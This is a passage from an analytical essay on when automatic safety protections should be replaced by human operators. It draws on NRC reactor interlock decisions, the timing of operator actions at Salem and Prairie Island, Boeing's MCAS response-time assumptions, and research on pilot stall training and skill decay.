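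If the alarm sounded during start-up, operators were to close the valve. If they couldn't, they were to stop raising the pressure and return to a safe shutdown. The interlock that blocked opening stayed in place, and so did the relief valves, which the analysis had shown were large enough to protect the weak pipes during cooling. Even after the NRC's letter, each plant that wanted to remove the automatic closure interlock had to apply separately and show that the general analysis fitted its design.

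The NRC therefore accepted removing one automatic action from a system with several other protections. After the change, an operator's mistake could still leave a valve open, but no single mistake with the control switch could open one at full pressure.

### Separating removal from the alarm

Miller and colleagues estimated that replacing the interlock at Vogtle with an alarm would reduce the frequency of Event V leaks from 2.28 to 1.48 per million years, a fall of 35 per cent. The alarm probably explains the fall, since removing a device that closes forgotten valves is unlikely to make forgotten valves less dangerous.

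The fall in leaks must therefore come mainly from the alarm. If an operator forgets a valve, an interlock can close it whether or not anyone responds to the alarm, so a plant with both should have fewer leaks than a plant with the alarm alone. Miller and colleagues did not include a plant with both in their comparison. Removing the interlock probably made leaks slightly more likely, but the alarm more than offset this. In both cases they compared, the largest source of leaks was one valve rupturing and then the other, which neither an interlock nor an alarm can prevent.

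The benefits for cooling, by contrast, come from removal alone, because the valve alarm does not contribute to them. Miller and colleagues estimated that removal would cut the chance of the cooling system failing by 25.5 per cent in the first three days of cooling and by 39.8 per cent over the following six weeks. The chance of failure would not change during the start of cooling, when other faults dominate.

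Removing the interlock also reduced the risk of high pressure in the reactor. During shutdown, one set of pumps adds water to the reactor while some water leaves through the cooling system. The interlock was there to close the suction valves and keep high pressure away from weak pipes. When it closed them by mistake, the outflow stopped but the inflow continued, and the pressure in the reactor rose. Removing it roughly halved the estimated frequency of one common type of pressure rise, from 0.445 to 0.222 per year of shutdown.

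A rough calculation shows how much the alarm mattered to the decision. Suppose a plant removes the interlock and adds nothing. On Chu and colleagues' figures it avoids about 3.4 core-damage accidents per million years. Let x be the number of extra leaks per million years, and w the harm from a leak compared with the harm from core damage during shutdown. Removal lowers expected harm if

w·x < 3.4

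If the two accidents are equally harmful (w = 1), the plant can accept up to 3.4 extra leaks, which would more than double Vogtle's original figure of 2.28. If a leak is ten times as harmful as the other accident, the plant can accept only 0.34 extra leaks, an increase of about 15 per cent.

Choosing w is difficult. A leak outside the containment bypasses the main barrier against a release, which suggests a high value. However, Jordan points out that the containment is often open during maintenance, so core damage during a shutdown could also release radioactive material. With the alarm, removal lowers the estimated leaks as well, so it is better for any value of w.

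These figures come from different plants and methods, and the manufacturer produced the ones for Vogtle. The NRC relied on the direction of the change rather than the exact values. That direction was the same at all four representative plants and in an earlier analysis of Diablo Canyon.

The calculation still does not show that removal was better than repair. The NRC estimated that two-channel logic with better alarms and procedures would have reduced the risk from false closures to 0.36 in a million, so removing the interlock could have reduced it by at most another 0.36 in a million. A supporter of repair could reasonably have asked for both that logic and the valve alarm. The case for removal over this repair depends on removal being simpler and keeping the relief valves connected to the reactor. It also depends on how much the new logic would have weakened the interlock, which the NRC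 had not estimated.

EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reports that losses of shutdown cooling dropped sharply after 1995 and that about two-thirds of US reactors had none between 2000 and 2009. Plants had changed their instruments, procedures and maintenance as well as their interlocks, so the drop does not show how much removing interlocks contributed.

### Why stall protection has no comparable count

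This comparison is harder to make for a stick pusher than it was for the nuclear analysts. They knew how many reactor-years their list covered, but a list like the NTSB's 16 false pushes on the Metro has to be divided by the hours flown to give a rate. False closures were also common and rarely did damage, so 25 of them gave a usable estimate of how often operators recovered. Most false pushes end harmlessly too, but analysts have to count pushes just above the runway separately from those at cruising height, and there are few examples of each.

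Even the nuclear analysts calculated the risk of leaks from failure rates for valves, relays and switches, and from standard estimates of human error, instead of counting how often their interlock was needed. An engineer can look up how often a motor-driven valve fails to close, but not how likely a crew is to let the airspeed decay without noticing and then pull back when the stick shaker starts.

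Measuring that chance directly would take far too long. Suppose an airline flew without pushers to find out whether pilots alone fail in one demand out of ten or one out of twenty. A standard statistical test would need about 150 demands to tell these rates apart with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the higher rate. With one demand per aircraft every hundred years, as in the invented example, that means about 15,000 aircraft-years of flying without protection. If pilots failed in one demand out of ten, about 15 aircraft would crash during the trial.

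Flight recorders offer a safer way to get much of the same information. Investigators could classify every push on one type of aircraft as genuine or false, noting the height of each push and the total hours flown by the fleet. For false pushes, the recordings would also show how much height the aircraft lost and how quickly the pilot regained control. These data would give s directly and a reasonable estimate of r, at least for heights where false pushes are fairly common.

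For genuine pushes, the most useful evidence is what the pilot was doing in the second or two before the pusher fired. The push probably prevented little if the pilot was already lowering the nose, but it was needed if the pilot was pulling back, as at Buffalo. A few dozen such recordings would give a better estimate of qh, the chance that the pilot alone would fail, than the opinions on which the argument now depends. They would not include stalls in which the pusher never fired, such as those on an iced wing, so investigators would have to search for these separately.

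Such a study would also need a record of every fault warning and how the crew responded, because a warning can do harm even when the system doesn't push the stick, as it probably did on flight 3378.

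## Whether the operator has time to act

When US reactor owners replaced the autoclosure interlock with an alarm, they relied on an operator to hear it, find the open valve and close it before the reactor reached full pressure. Pressure builds slowly during a start-up, so the operator has time. An operator who takes over other automatic actions often has much less. During the 1990s a growing number of plants began to rely on operators in place of automatic equipment, often without considering whether people could do the job. In response, the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (October 1997) warned all US reactor owners about the practice.

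### The rule for safety limits

A safety limit bounds a quantity, such as reactor pressure, to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The notice repeats earlier NRC guidance that an automatic system must correct the problem before the quantity reaches the limit. If that system is faulty, the owner may not treat it as working just because an operator would step in. Operators may still act to make the plant safe, but their action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

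The rule applies to an owner who wants to keep running a plant while an automatic function is defective. The owner can still ask the NRC to approve a permanent change, as owners did with the autoclosure interlock. For functions that do not protect a safety limit, the NRC allowed temporary manual action but expected few proposals to succeed.

Owners could make some changes without the NRC's approval, but not changes that might make an accident more likely or more harmful, create a new kind of accident or reduce a safety margin. The NRC found that replacing automatic actions with manual ones usually did at least one of these. One exception was a change to a system for taking samples after an accident. It gave operators more steps to carry out, but a mistake would have had almost no effect on the accident.

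The NRC's reviews of such proposals typically cover nine points, which fall into four groups:

- what operators have to do, and whether they have the procedures, training, extra staff and equipment to do it
- what conditions they will work in, such as heat or radiation, and how they will get in and out
- which instruments show them that the action is needed, and later that it has worked
- whether they can recover from a plausible mistake, how long that takes, and how much the action matters to the plant's overall risk.

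### Prairie Island and Salem

In 1995 the owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota found that an emergency pipe could not draw enough river water for the cooling pumps after an earthquake. The owner planned for operators to shut off cooling water to less important equipment. It assumed they would have time to do this because a canal would keep supplying water for at least an hour and the river would not fall to its low level during that hour, although the canal had not been designed to survive an earthquake.

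The NRC objected that the plant's safety analysis had never evaluated using the canal. Operators might also isolate the wrong equipment or forget a step, which could cause a malfunction the analysis had not covered. The NRC took enforcement action against the owner. The owner had assumed the operators would have an hour because they needed time, when it should first have worked out how long the water would last.

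In the second case, at Salem 2 in New Jersey, operators had minutes to act. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses water, emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs out, the pumps have to switch to water collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment. In 1989 the NRC approved a design in which some valves switched over automatically. Operators still had more than ten actions to take, starting when an alarm showed that the tank was low. If the water fell to a second, lower mark, they had to stop the pumps drawing from the tank because those pumps might suck in air.

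The owner later realised that operators might not finish before the water reached the lower mark, partly because a set of spray pumps drained the tank faster than it had assumed. In March 1996 the owner introduced a procedure that allowed the flow of cooling water to stop for a few minutes. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-60* (1997), the plan allotted operators 11.8 minutes after a small pipe break, but the water would reach the lower mark after 10. After a break in the line from an accumulator, a pressurised tank of reserve water, it allotted 12.9 minutes, but the water would reach the mark after 7.9. The core would therefore be without the emergency pumps for 1.8 minutes in the first case and 5 in the second. The October notice gives a slightly different allowance for the small break, 11.3 minutes.

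NRC inspectors concluded in 1997 that the owner lacked adequate evidence for these times in the hardest case, when a valve between the tank and the pumps failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the crews' timed trials left out the extra steps it would require. The owner had also not allowed for plausible mistakes. Stopping the pumps added the risk that they would not restart, and their manufacturers advised against restarting them so soon.

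The owner then revised the procedure so that operators could finish without interrupting the flow. Every crew did this on the simulator well within the time allowed. The NRC accepted the result but did not report whether the exercises included the failed valve.

### Minimum times and measured times

The NRC judged claims about operators' speed using ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. The October 1997 notice cites the 1984 edition. The standard helps designers decide whether an operator may take a safety action or whether it has to be automatic. It sets minimum intervals that the plant's design must give the operator. If the plant can't provide them, the designers may not rely on the operator.

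These intervals are longer than a practised operator is likely to need. According to the scope of a later edition, reproduced in the GlobalSpec catalogue, the intervals include a safety margin, and plants should not use them to set times for procedures or training. Owners could use times from other sources if their analysis accounted for human performance.

The standard also allows an operator to perform a safety action only if a single error in a single manipulation, such as turning the wrong switch, would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. An action can fail this test even when the operator has plenty of time.

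The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. It covers how plants should identify manual actions that have a time limit, and how to calculate, validate, track and document the time.

The NRC's guidance for its reviewers, *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), relies less on standard intervals. It warns that the intervals in ANSI/ANS-58.8 came from tests on analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones. Instead, the owner works out the time available from how the plant behaves in the accident, and estimates the time required from a detailed list of the operators' steps, including diagnosis. The time available must exceed the time required by some margin, and one acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single plausible mistake.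 If the margin is less than about 30 minutes, the NRC looks more closely.

The owner then times every crew on a full simulator of the plant. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Suppose the owner estimates 9 minutes and four crews take 7, 8, 9 and 10 minutes. Their average is 8.5 minutes, which is within the estimate. If the margin is 5 minutes, the time needed to correct the worst mistake, the slowest crew needs 15 minutes in total. The action passes if 20 minutes are available but fails if only 14 are, even though the average time plus the margin is only 13.5 minutes. If no manual method can pass, the NRC advises considering automation. If the crews pass, the owner must still monitor whether they keep the skill.

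The rule about safety limits is also still in use. The NRC (2019) repeats it in an inspection manual chapter that remains on its list of current chapters. An owner who temporarily replaces any other automatic action with a manual one must first write a procedure and train the staff to use it.

### Four seconds for MCAS

Pilots near a stall, or countering a false nose-down command, may have only seconds to act. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed when certifying the 737 MAX that the crew would readily notice a false MCAS command and counter it with the normal controls, then immediately use the trim switches, which move the tailplane, to take the extra force off the column. Boeing also assumed that if the tailplane kept moving, the crew would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions were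 consistent with FAA guidance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts the assumed response time at four seconds.

Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, so it rated a false MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". That rating did not require MCAS to use more than one angle-of-attack vane.

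Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the tailplane as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the false vane signal that would trigger MCAS. On the real flights, that signal also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the crew's response. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to take all the possible alerts into account.

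Diagnosis was also difficult because the memorised procedure was for a tailplane that kept moving, whereas MCAS moved it for up to about ten seconds, stopped, and started again five seconds after the pilot finished trimming. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the signs of a false MCAS command differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis.

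Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false MCAS command in a simulator, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's (2020) summary of the investigation. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". A Boeing employee wrote in a November 2012 email, quoted by Fortune (2020), that "the reaction time was long". According to CBS News, six internal Boeing reports recorded the result over several years, but the company did not tell the FAA or its customers. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect.

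One test pilot's result is weak evidence about the average pilot. But a Boeing test pilot was probably better prepared than an airline crew who had never heard of MCAS. The test also came before March 2016, when Boeing allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing had pilots assess the stronger version in a simulator and left the hazard rating unchanged.

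In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but he recognised that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could gradually end up with the tailplane far out of position. This is close to what happened on Lion Air flight 610.

Boeing's assumptions about reaction time may still have complied with the rules. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) describes an unfinished FAA review, begun in January 2019, which found that Boeing had met every certification requirement. According to the House committee, the draft also implied that these assumptions were faulty.

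### What a time budget changes

The times in these cases range from seconds to hours:

| Task | Time available or assumed | Time taken or allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Recover after the stick shaker, ATR 42 at Lubbock | about 1 second before the stall | the crew did not prevent the stall |
| Counter a false MCAS command | 4 seconds assumed | more than 10 seconds for one test pilot |
| Switch pumps to the sump, Salem 2 | 7.9 to 10 minutes before pumps must stop | 11.8 to 12.9 minutes allotted |
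| Isolate cooling loads, Prairie Island | at least 1 hour assumed | no published time |
| Restore shutdown cooling, Davis-Besse | at least 2.5 hours, since no lasting damage occurred | 2.5 hours |

More time makes it easier to justify removing a function, because it lowers qh, the chance that the operator alone will fail. Using rough figures from 1982, the NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* assumes that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 when they have to act quickly under stress and once in 1,000 when they have more time.

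If a demand occurs once every hundred years and qa is the automatic system's failure rate, 0.0001, the function prevents 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.0001) = 0.000099 accidents a year when time is short. When the operator has longer, it prevents 0.01 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.000009, one-eleventh as many. The failure rates were assumptions, however, and the NRC thought a closer analysis might change its assessment of costs and benefits by a factor of ten to a hundred. It closed the issue in 2000 without requiring more automation, partly because plants had improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

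A shortage of time can also count against the function, because it raises r, the chance that the operator fails to recover from a false action. The NRC's cases concerned whether an operator could replace an automatic action, whereas the four seconds in the MCAS assessment were for stopping one. Close to the ground, a pilot may have too little time to recover from a real stall without a pusher, and too little to recover from a false push. Anyone comparing removal with the alternatives should measure both the time available to replace the function and the time available to recover from its false action.

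### The crew that recovered

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, another crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. The left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker vibrated for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and they countered it with the trim switches. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down.

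The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the tailplane. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

This is good evidence that pilots could control the aircraft without knowing about MCAS, but poor evidence that they could respond within four seconds. MCAS paused for five seconds after each use of the trim switches, and the crew went through several cycles before they reached the right procedure. They had time for this because they kept correcting the trim while they looked for the cause. The captain's decision to switch the motor back on was a useful experiment, but it took time and allowed MCAS to activate again.

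The crew of flight 610 also had minutes to act. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS did not act because it worked only with the flaps fully retracted. Nobody had told them about the system, so they had little chance of understanding why the problem had stopped. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered most of these commands but did not fully counter the last few. They would have had enough time to use the cutout switches if they had identified the problem, but they had to respond every few seconds while trying to work it out.

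On the Ethiopian flight, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS command. But they had not fully corrected the trim first, so they still had to pull hard to stay level. The flight recorder shows that the tailplane moved briefly twice in response to the pilots' trim switches about half a minute before impact, which suggests that they had reconnected the trim motor. MCAS acted again five seconds later. The crew had found the right procedure, but it did not save the aircraft because the tailplane was already out of position.

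The NTSB found that the three crews each responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. If these were the only flights with a false MCAS command and their outcomes were independent, two crashes in three flights are consistent with an r between about 9 and 99 per cent. Even 9 per cent is nine times the value used for the invented pusher. Any unrecorded recoveries by other crews would lower the estimate.

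The first crew's success did not protect the next crew. According to the NTSB, the first captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the control forces, but the NTSB does not list the repeated nose-down trimming among his reports.

### A test for enough time

Engineers can adapt the NRC's method for aircraft. They first calculate how long the crew has before recovery becomes impossible, assuming the lowest height and worst conditions in which the function might be needed. They then time crews from the first sign of trouble until the aircraft is safe again, so that the measurement includes noticing and diagnosing the problem. The slowest crew must finish with enough time left to correct one plausible mistake. No crew could have met this standard in the icing conditions at Lubbock, where the stick shaker gave one second's warning.

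The trial should start with the original fault and reproduce all its effects. For MCAS, that means feeding the simulator a false vane reading and letting the stick shaker and all the other warnings go off. For a stick pusher, some crews should face a real approach to a stall without the pusher, and others a false push. These trials measure qh and r separately. The pilots should be ordinary airline crews who don't know which event is coming, though a real emergency will still surprise them more.

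A reactor has few enough crews for the owner to test them all, but thousands of pilots may fly one type of airliner, so manufacturers have to test a sample. If all 30 crews in a random sample succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. About 300 crews would all have to succeed to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. Tests with a handful of pilots can therefore show that a response is possible, but not that crews will nearly always manage it.

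If crews fail the test, designers can keep the action automatic or make the response quicker. Boeing had already done the second on the KC-46, a military tanker with an earlier version of MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's pilots could stop MCAS by pulling back on the control column, as a pilot would naturally do when the nose drops. Pilots of the original 737 MAX first had to work out which procedure to use.

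## Whether training makes operators reliable enough

Training can teach a crew in advance which procedure to use, so they need less time to respond. Anyone who proposes to remove a stick pusher and rely on pilots has to show that training lowers qh, the chance that the crew alone fails to deal with a real stall, and that qh stays low until the next training session.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

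Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they practised in training. When the same emergencies arose in situations that differed from the usual drills, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the 2013 study. Testing only the practised versions would have missed these problems. Geven said they arose because routine drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

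Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, studied stalls in particular. They gave 20 airline pilots a 20-minute briefing on the FAA's recovery steps and had them practise recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice. A tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without alerting the pilot.

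On one of these occasions, the pilots knew the stall was coming. On the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and that they were about to judge illusions of movement. Just as this unexpected stall began, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale next to the throttles, so that they looked away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

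| Recovery step | Pilots who met the standard, expected stall | Pilots who met the standard, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic thrust control early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly and far enough, without setting off the stick shaker again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

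The pilots took 2.0 seconds on average to make their first control input when they expected the stall and 4.1 seconds when they didn't. Their average height loss rose from 1,508 to 1,693 feet.

All 20 pilots recovered both times, so the experiment shows that surprise makes recovery slower and less orderly but not that it causes crashes. The drop from 16 to 6 also looks worse than it was, because a pilot who pushed the nose down but made a large rolling input at about the same moment counted as failing that step. Some of the delay probably came from looking away from the displays, and half an hour of practice may not have made anyone proficient. A slower recovery could still be dangerous on final approach, where a pilot may not have 1,700 feet to lose.

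The pilots were also not much more anxious during the surprise stall than during the expected one, so the experiment could not show what further effect fear has. A 2026 study, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, gives some indication. Pilots with a stronger startle response to a simulated event also slowed down more on a listening task they were doing at the same time. But the events that startled pilots most were not consistently the ones that slowed them most, probably because the events also differed in workload.

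### Making practice less predictable

If predictable drills are the problem, varied practice should help. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this in a simulator with 20 other airline pilots, who spent about half an hour flying a light twin-propeller aircraft with engine and rudder failures. Ten of them knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated the same versions of it. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the types of failure, varied their timing and side as well as the wind, and did not say beforehand what would go wrong.

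All the pilots then took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the ten with predictable practice did, and four of the other eight lost control in the air.

That is a large difference for so little training. But the two groups performed about equally well in another test, in which the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low, a fault neither group had practised. Varied practice seems to help pilots apply what they have learned to a new situation, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at handling surprises in general. An airline that removed a pusher would therefore need its pilots to practise stalls specifically, in many forms. The pilots also took the tests straight after practising, so the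 tests did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

Aviation Performance Solutions' *Study Shows Significant Performance Gains from Integrated UPRT at United Aviate Academy* (2025) describes a longer course. The company tested student pilots with a surprise upset before and after the course and reports significant gains. A former NASA and FAA specialist reviewed the study, but the company sells the course. Student pilots also have more to learn than airline pilots, so the course might help an experienced crew less.

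Pilots can also learn a short routine for calming themselves and assessing the situation after being startled. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* is based on interviews with ten airline pilots who had learned such a routine. They found it useful and said it reduced their stress, but on the job they seldom used the whole routine and mostly chose the steps that seemed worthwhile.

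### Skills that fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills airline pilots keep when automation does most of the flying. Their 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off. Even so, most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well.

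The pilots' mental skills had declined more. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four missed a descent they had just read aloud from the chart.

The researchers also blocked the airspeed measurement system, so every airspeed display in the cockpit showed the same false value, and disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stick shaker went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first activation, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two activations, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said that their airline's training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had practised only a few standard failures.

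This is close to what a crew without a pusher would face. Two of the 16 pilots (12.5 per cent) did not lower the nose at the first warning, which is near the 10 per cent assumed for qh in the earlier invented examples. With so few pilots, however, the true share could be anywhere between about 2 and 38 per cent, and a pilot who misses the first warning may still recover at the second. A real copilot would also point out problems, which the other pilot in the simulator was instructed not to do.

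Throughout the session, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who thought about things other than the flight more often also had more stick shaker activations during the airspeed failure (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their diagnostic skills if they follow the automation closely and lose them if they let their minds wander. A correlation among 16 people can't establish that, but if it is right, hours in the cockpit are a poor measure of readiness.

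The best evidence on how quickly these skills fade comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying and tested them again four months later. The pilots' handling skills had lasted well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Recovering from a stall depends on both kinds of skill. Pilots can easily remember to push the column forward, but their ability to recognise a stall probably fades sooner.

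The invented pusher that misfires once in twenty years shows why it matters when researchers test the pilots. Its false pushes destroy 0.0005 aircraft a year. Suppose that training cuts qh from 0.1 to 0.04, and that this gain disappears at a steady rate over the next twelve months. On the day after training, the pusher's benefit is

0.01 × (0.04 − 0.005) = 0.00035

and engineers should apparently remove it. But if pilots train once a year, qh averages 0.07 over the year. The benefit is then 0.00065, and the pusher should stay. If they train every six months, qh averages 0.055, the benefit is 0.0005, and the two sides are equal.

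Training can also strengthen the case for keeping the pusher. If the pilots also practise recovering from false pushes, and this halves r from 0.01 to 0.005, the harm falls to 0.00025 a year. The pusher is then worth keeping even on the day after training.

### Stall training after 2009

At the time of the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, US airline pilots did not practise full stalls, because their simulators could not reproduce them. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* explains that they practised "approaches to stall" instead, which the simulators could reproduce. It warns that pilots who get used to a simulator's imperfections can come to accept wrong ideas about the real aircraft.

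Stall training, for example, had emphasised applying full thrust immediately and losing little or no altitude. This works if the wing is still some way from stalling, but a pilot determined to hold altitude has a reason to keep the nose up, which prevents recovery from a real stall.

In its 2012 circular, the FAA dropped this approach. It advised pilots to reduce the angle of attack first, then manage the thrust and return to safe flight. Examiners should now judge whether the pilot responds promptly and correctly, instead of how much height the aircraft loses. Pilots should treat the first sign of a stall as if it were a full stall, and those flying aircraft with a stick pusher should experience the pusher in training. The FAA also warned that some pilots would have to unlearn their old technique.

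The circular did not cover full stalls, and the industry and the government were still working out guidance for them. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a US law passed after the Colgan crash directed the FAA to make stall and upset recovery training in simulators compulsory for airlines by 12 March 2019. The simulators had to meet new standards for representing flight at high angles of attack. As part of the approval process, test pilots who have fully stalled the same aircraft or a similar one judge the simulator.

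Manufacturers do not always need to stall an aircraft repeatedly to get the data. The Flight Safety Foundation describes StallBox, which connects to an existing simulator and adds stall behaviour representative of the aircraft type. This may be good enough for teaching recovery, but it is less useful for estimating qh, because the simulated aircraft may not roll or drop its nose like a particular aircraft with ice or damage on its wing.

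According to the FAA, simulators also fail to reproduce the sensation of g-forces, give weak motion cues after the first sign of a stall, and become less accurate when the pilot strays far from the manoeuvres for which they have been validated. Rogers, Boquet and colleagues noted in a report for the FAA's Office of Aerospace Medicine that apparently no earlier research had shown that upset training in a simulator carries over to an aeroplane in flight. Airlines were already providing such training. A crew that succeeds in a simulator has shown that it knows the recovery, but may still do worse when the danger is real.

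Practising full stalls could also do harm, though this is disputed. To reach a full stall, the pilot has to ignore the stick shaker for a few seconds, and some training experts fear that this teaches pilots to suppress their response to a warning, according to *Negative transfer of training*. They would rather have pilots respond at once every time. But pilots who always recover at the first warning never feel what comes after it, and in icing conditions that may come with no earlier warning. The FAA's 2012 guidance compromised by letting instructors ask a pilot to ignore some warnings as a demonstration, but requiring the pilot to recover at the first sign in a test.

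### The Mitsubishi MU-2

Evidence from real operations avoids the limits of simulators, but it is hard to separate the effect of training from that of other changes. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* attributes a large improvement in safety to pilot training and cites a fall in fatal accidents from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years. Aircraft, engines, navigation and automatic protection also improved greatly over those decades, so training can't account for the whole fall.

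The Mitsubishi MU-2, a twin-engined turboprop, may be a better case. Under a special rule, SFAR 108, the FAA made training specific to the MU-2 compulsory for its pilots but did not require a redesign of the aircraft. Since the training changed while the aircraft stayed much the same, comparing accidents before and after the rule should in principle show what the training achieved.

The number of accidents alone would be misleading, however. Suppose a fleet has 10 accidents in 50,000 flying hours before a training rule and 3 in 30,000 hours after it. Accidents have fallen by 70 per cent, but partly because the aircraft flew less. The accident rate has only halved, from 20 to 10 per 100,000 hours. Even that could be luck, because if the rule had no effect, there would still be about a 22 per cent chance of three or fewer of the 13 accidents happening in the second period.

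Compulsory training may also change who flies the aircraft, because some owners will sell rather than pay for it. If those owners flew least or trained least, the remaining pilots would have had fewer accidents even without the course. The rule would then have reduced accidents, but much of the reduction would come from the change in pilots rather than from what the course taught. An airline that trained its existing pilots and removed their pushers could not count on that part of the reduction.

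Regulators also tend to act after an unusually bad run of accidents, when the accident rate is likely to fall whatever they do. A fair comparison would use a long period before the rule and include similar turboprops that had no such rule over the same years. It would also count the accidents that the training was meant to prevent separately from others, such as engine failures caused by poor maintenance.

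The MU-2 rule also required pilots to learn a stall technique after regulators had decided it was wrong. The curriculum in SFAR 108 taught pilots to limit the loss of height in a stall, as was normal when the FAA wrote it. The standard later changed to reducing the angle of attack first, and AIN reported that the MU-2 curriculum conflicted with the new standard and that the FAA would have to act to update the programme.

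A mistake in a curriculum may lead all the pilots who learn from it to make the same error, just as a faulty calibration procedure can affect every vane in a workshop. A second pilot in the cockpit is then less of a safeguard. Correcting a curriculum is cheaper than redesigning an aircraft, but pilots learn the correction only at their next training session, and they may keep the old habit even then.

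### The Hawker stall tests

Crews of the Hawker 800XP and 900XP business jets should never experience a real stall in normal service, because the stick shaker and stick pusher act first. But after certain maintenance on the wing, the manufacturer requires a test flight in which the crew slows the aircraft until the pusher activates, because very small defects can change how the aircraft stalls. Mechanics have to fit some parts of the wing to within a few hundredths of an inch.

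The NTSB's *Establish Pilot Training and Experience Qualification Criteria and Stall Test Plan* (2026) covers two of these flights, in which five people died. The crews were qualified to fly the aircraft in normal operations, but the NTSB considered them unprepared for what happened.

The captain of the first flight, over Utah in February 2024, had taken part in one stall test, as second in command four years earlier. The copilot had never flown one. Both had trained in a simulator within the previous year, but the stall part was only a demonstration. According to an instructor at the training centre, trainees let the autopilot slow the aircraft until the stick shaker started, then waited to see the stick pusher activate. They did not have to show any proficiency.

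The aircraft had probably picked up ice in cloud during the climb. The wing stalled just as the stick shaker started and before the stick pusher activated, so the crew had no advance warning. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right. The crew applied full opposite roll control and full power and pulled the column all the way back, which worsened the stall and the spin that followed. They did not recover, although the stall began near 20,000 feet.

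The second crash was in Michigan in October 2025. The maintenance company had given the crew a list of experienced stall test pilots for hire, but the crew flew the stall test themselves. Their last training, five months earlier, had included an ungraded demonstration of the stick pusher. The aircraft began descending rapidly from 14,000 feet, and a crew member radioed that they were in a stall and recovering. When the NTSB published its report in January 2026, it was still investigating and had not established whether the protection worked or what the crew did with the controls.

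These crews knew they were approaching a stall, had plenty of height and carried no passengers except a maintenance representative on the second flight. But they had not practised a stall in which the aircraft rolled violently before the pusher acted. The Utah crew's response therefore fits the 2013 simulator results for emergencies in unfamiliar forms.

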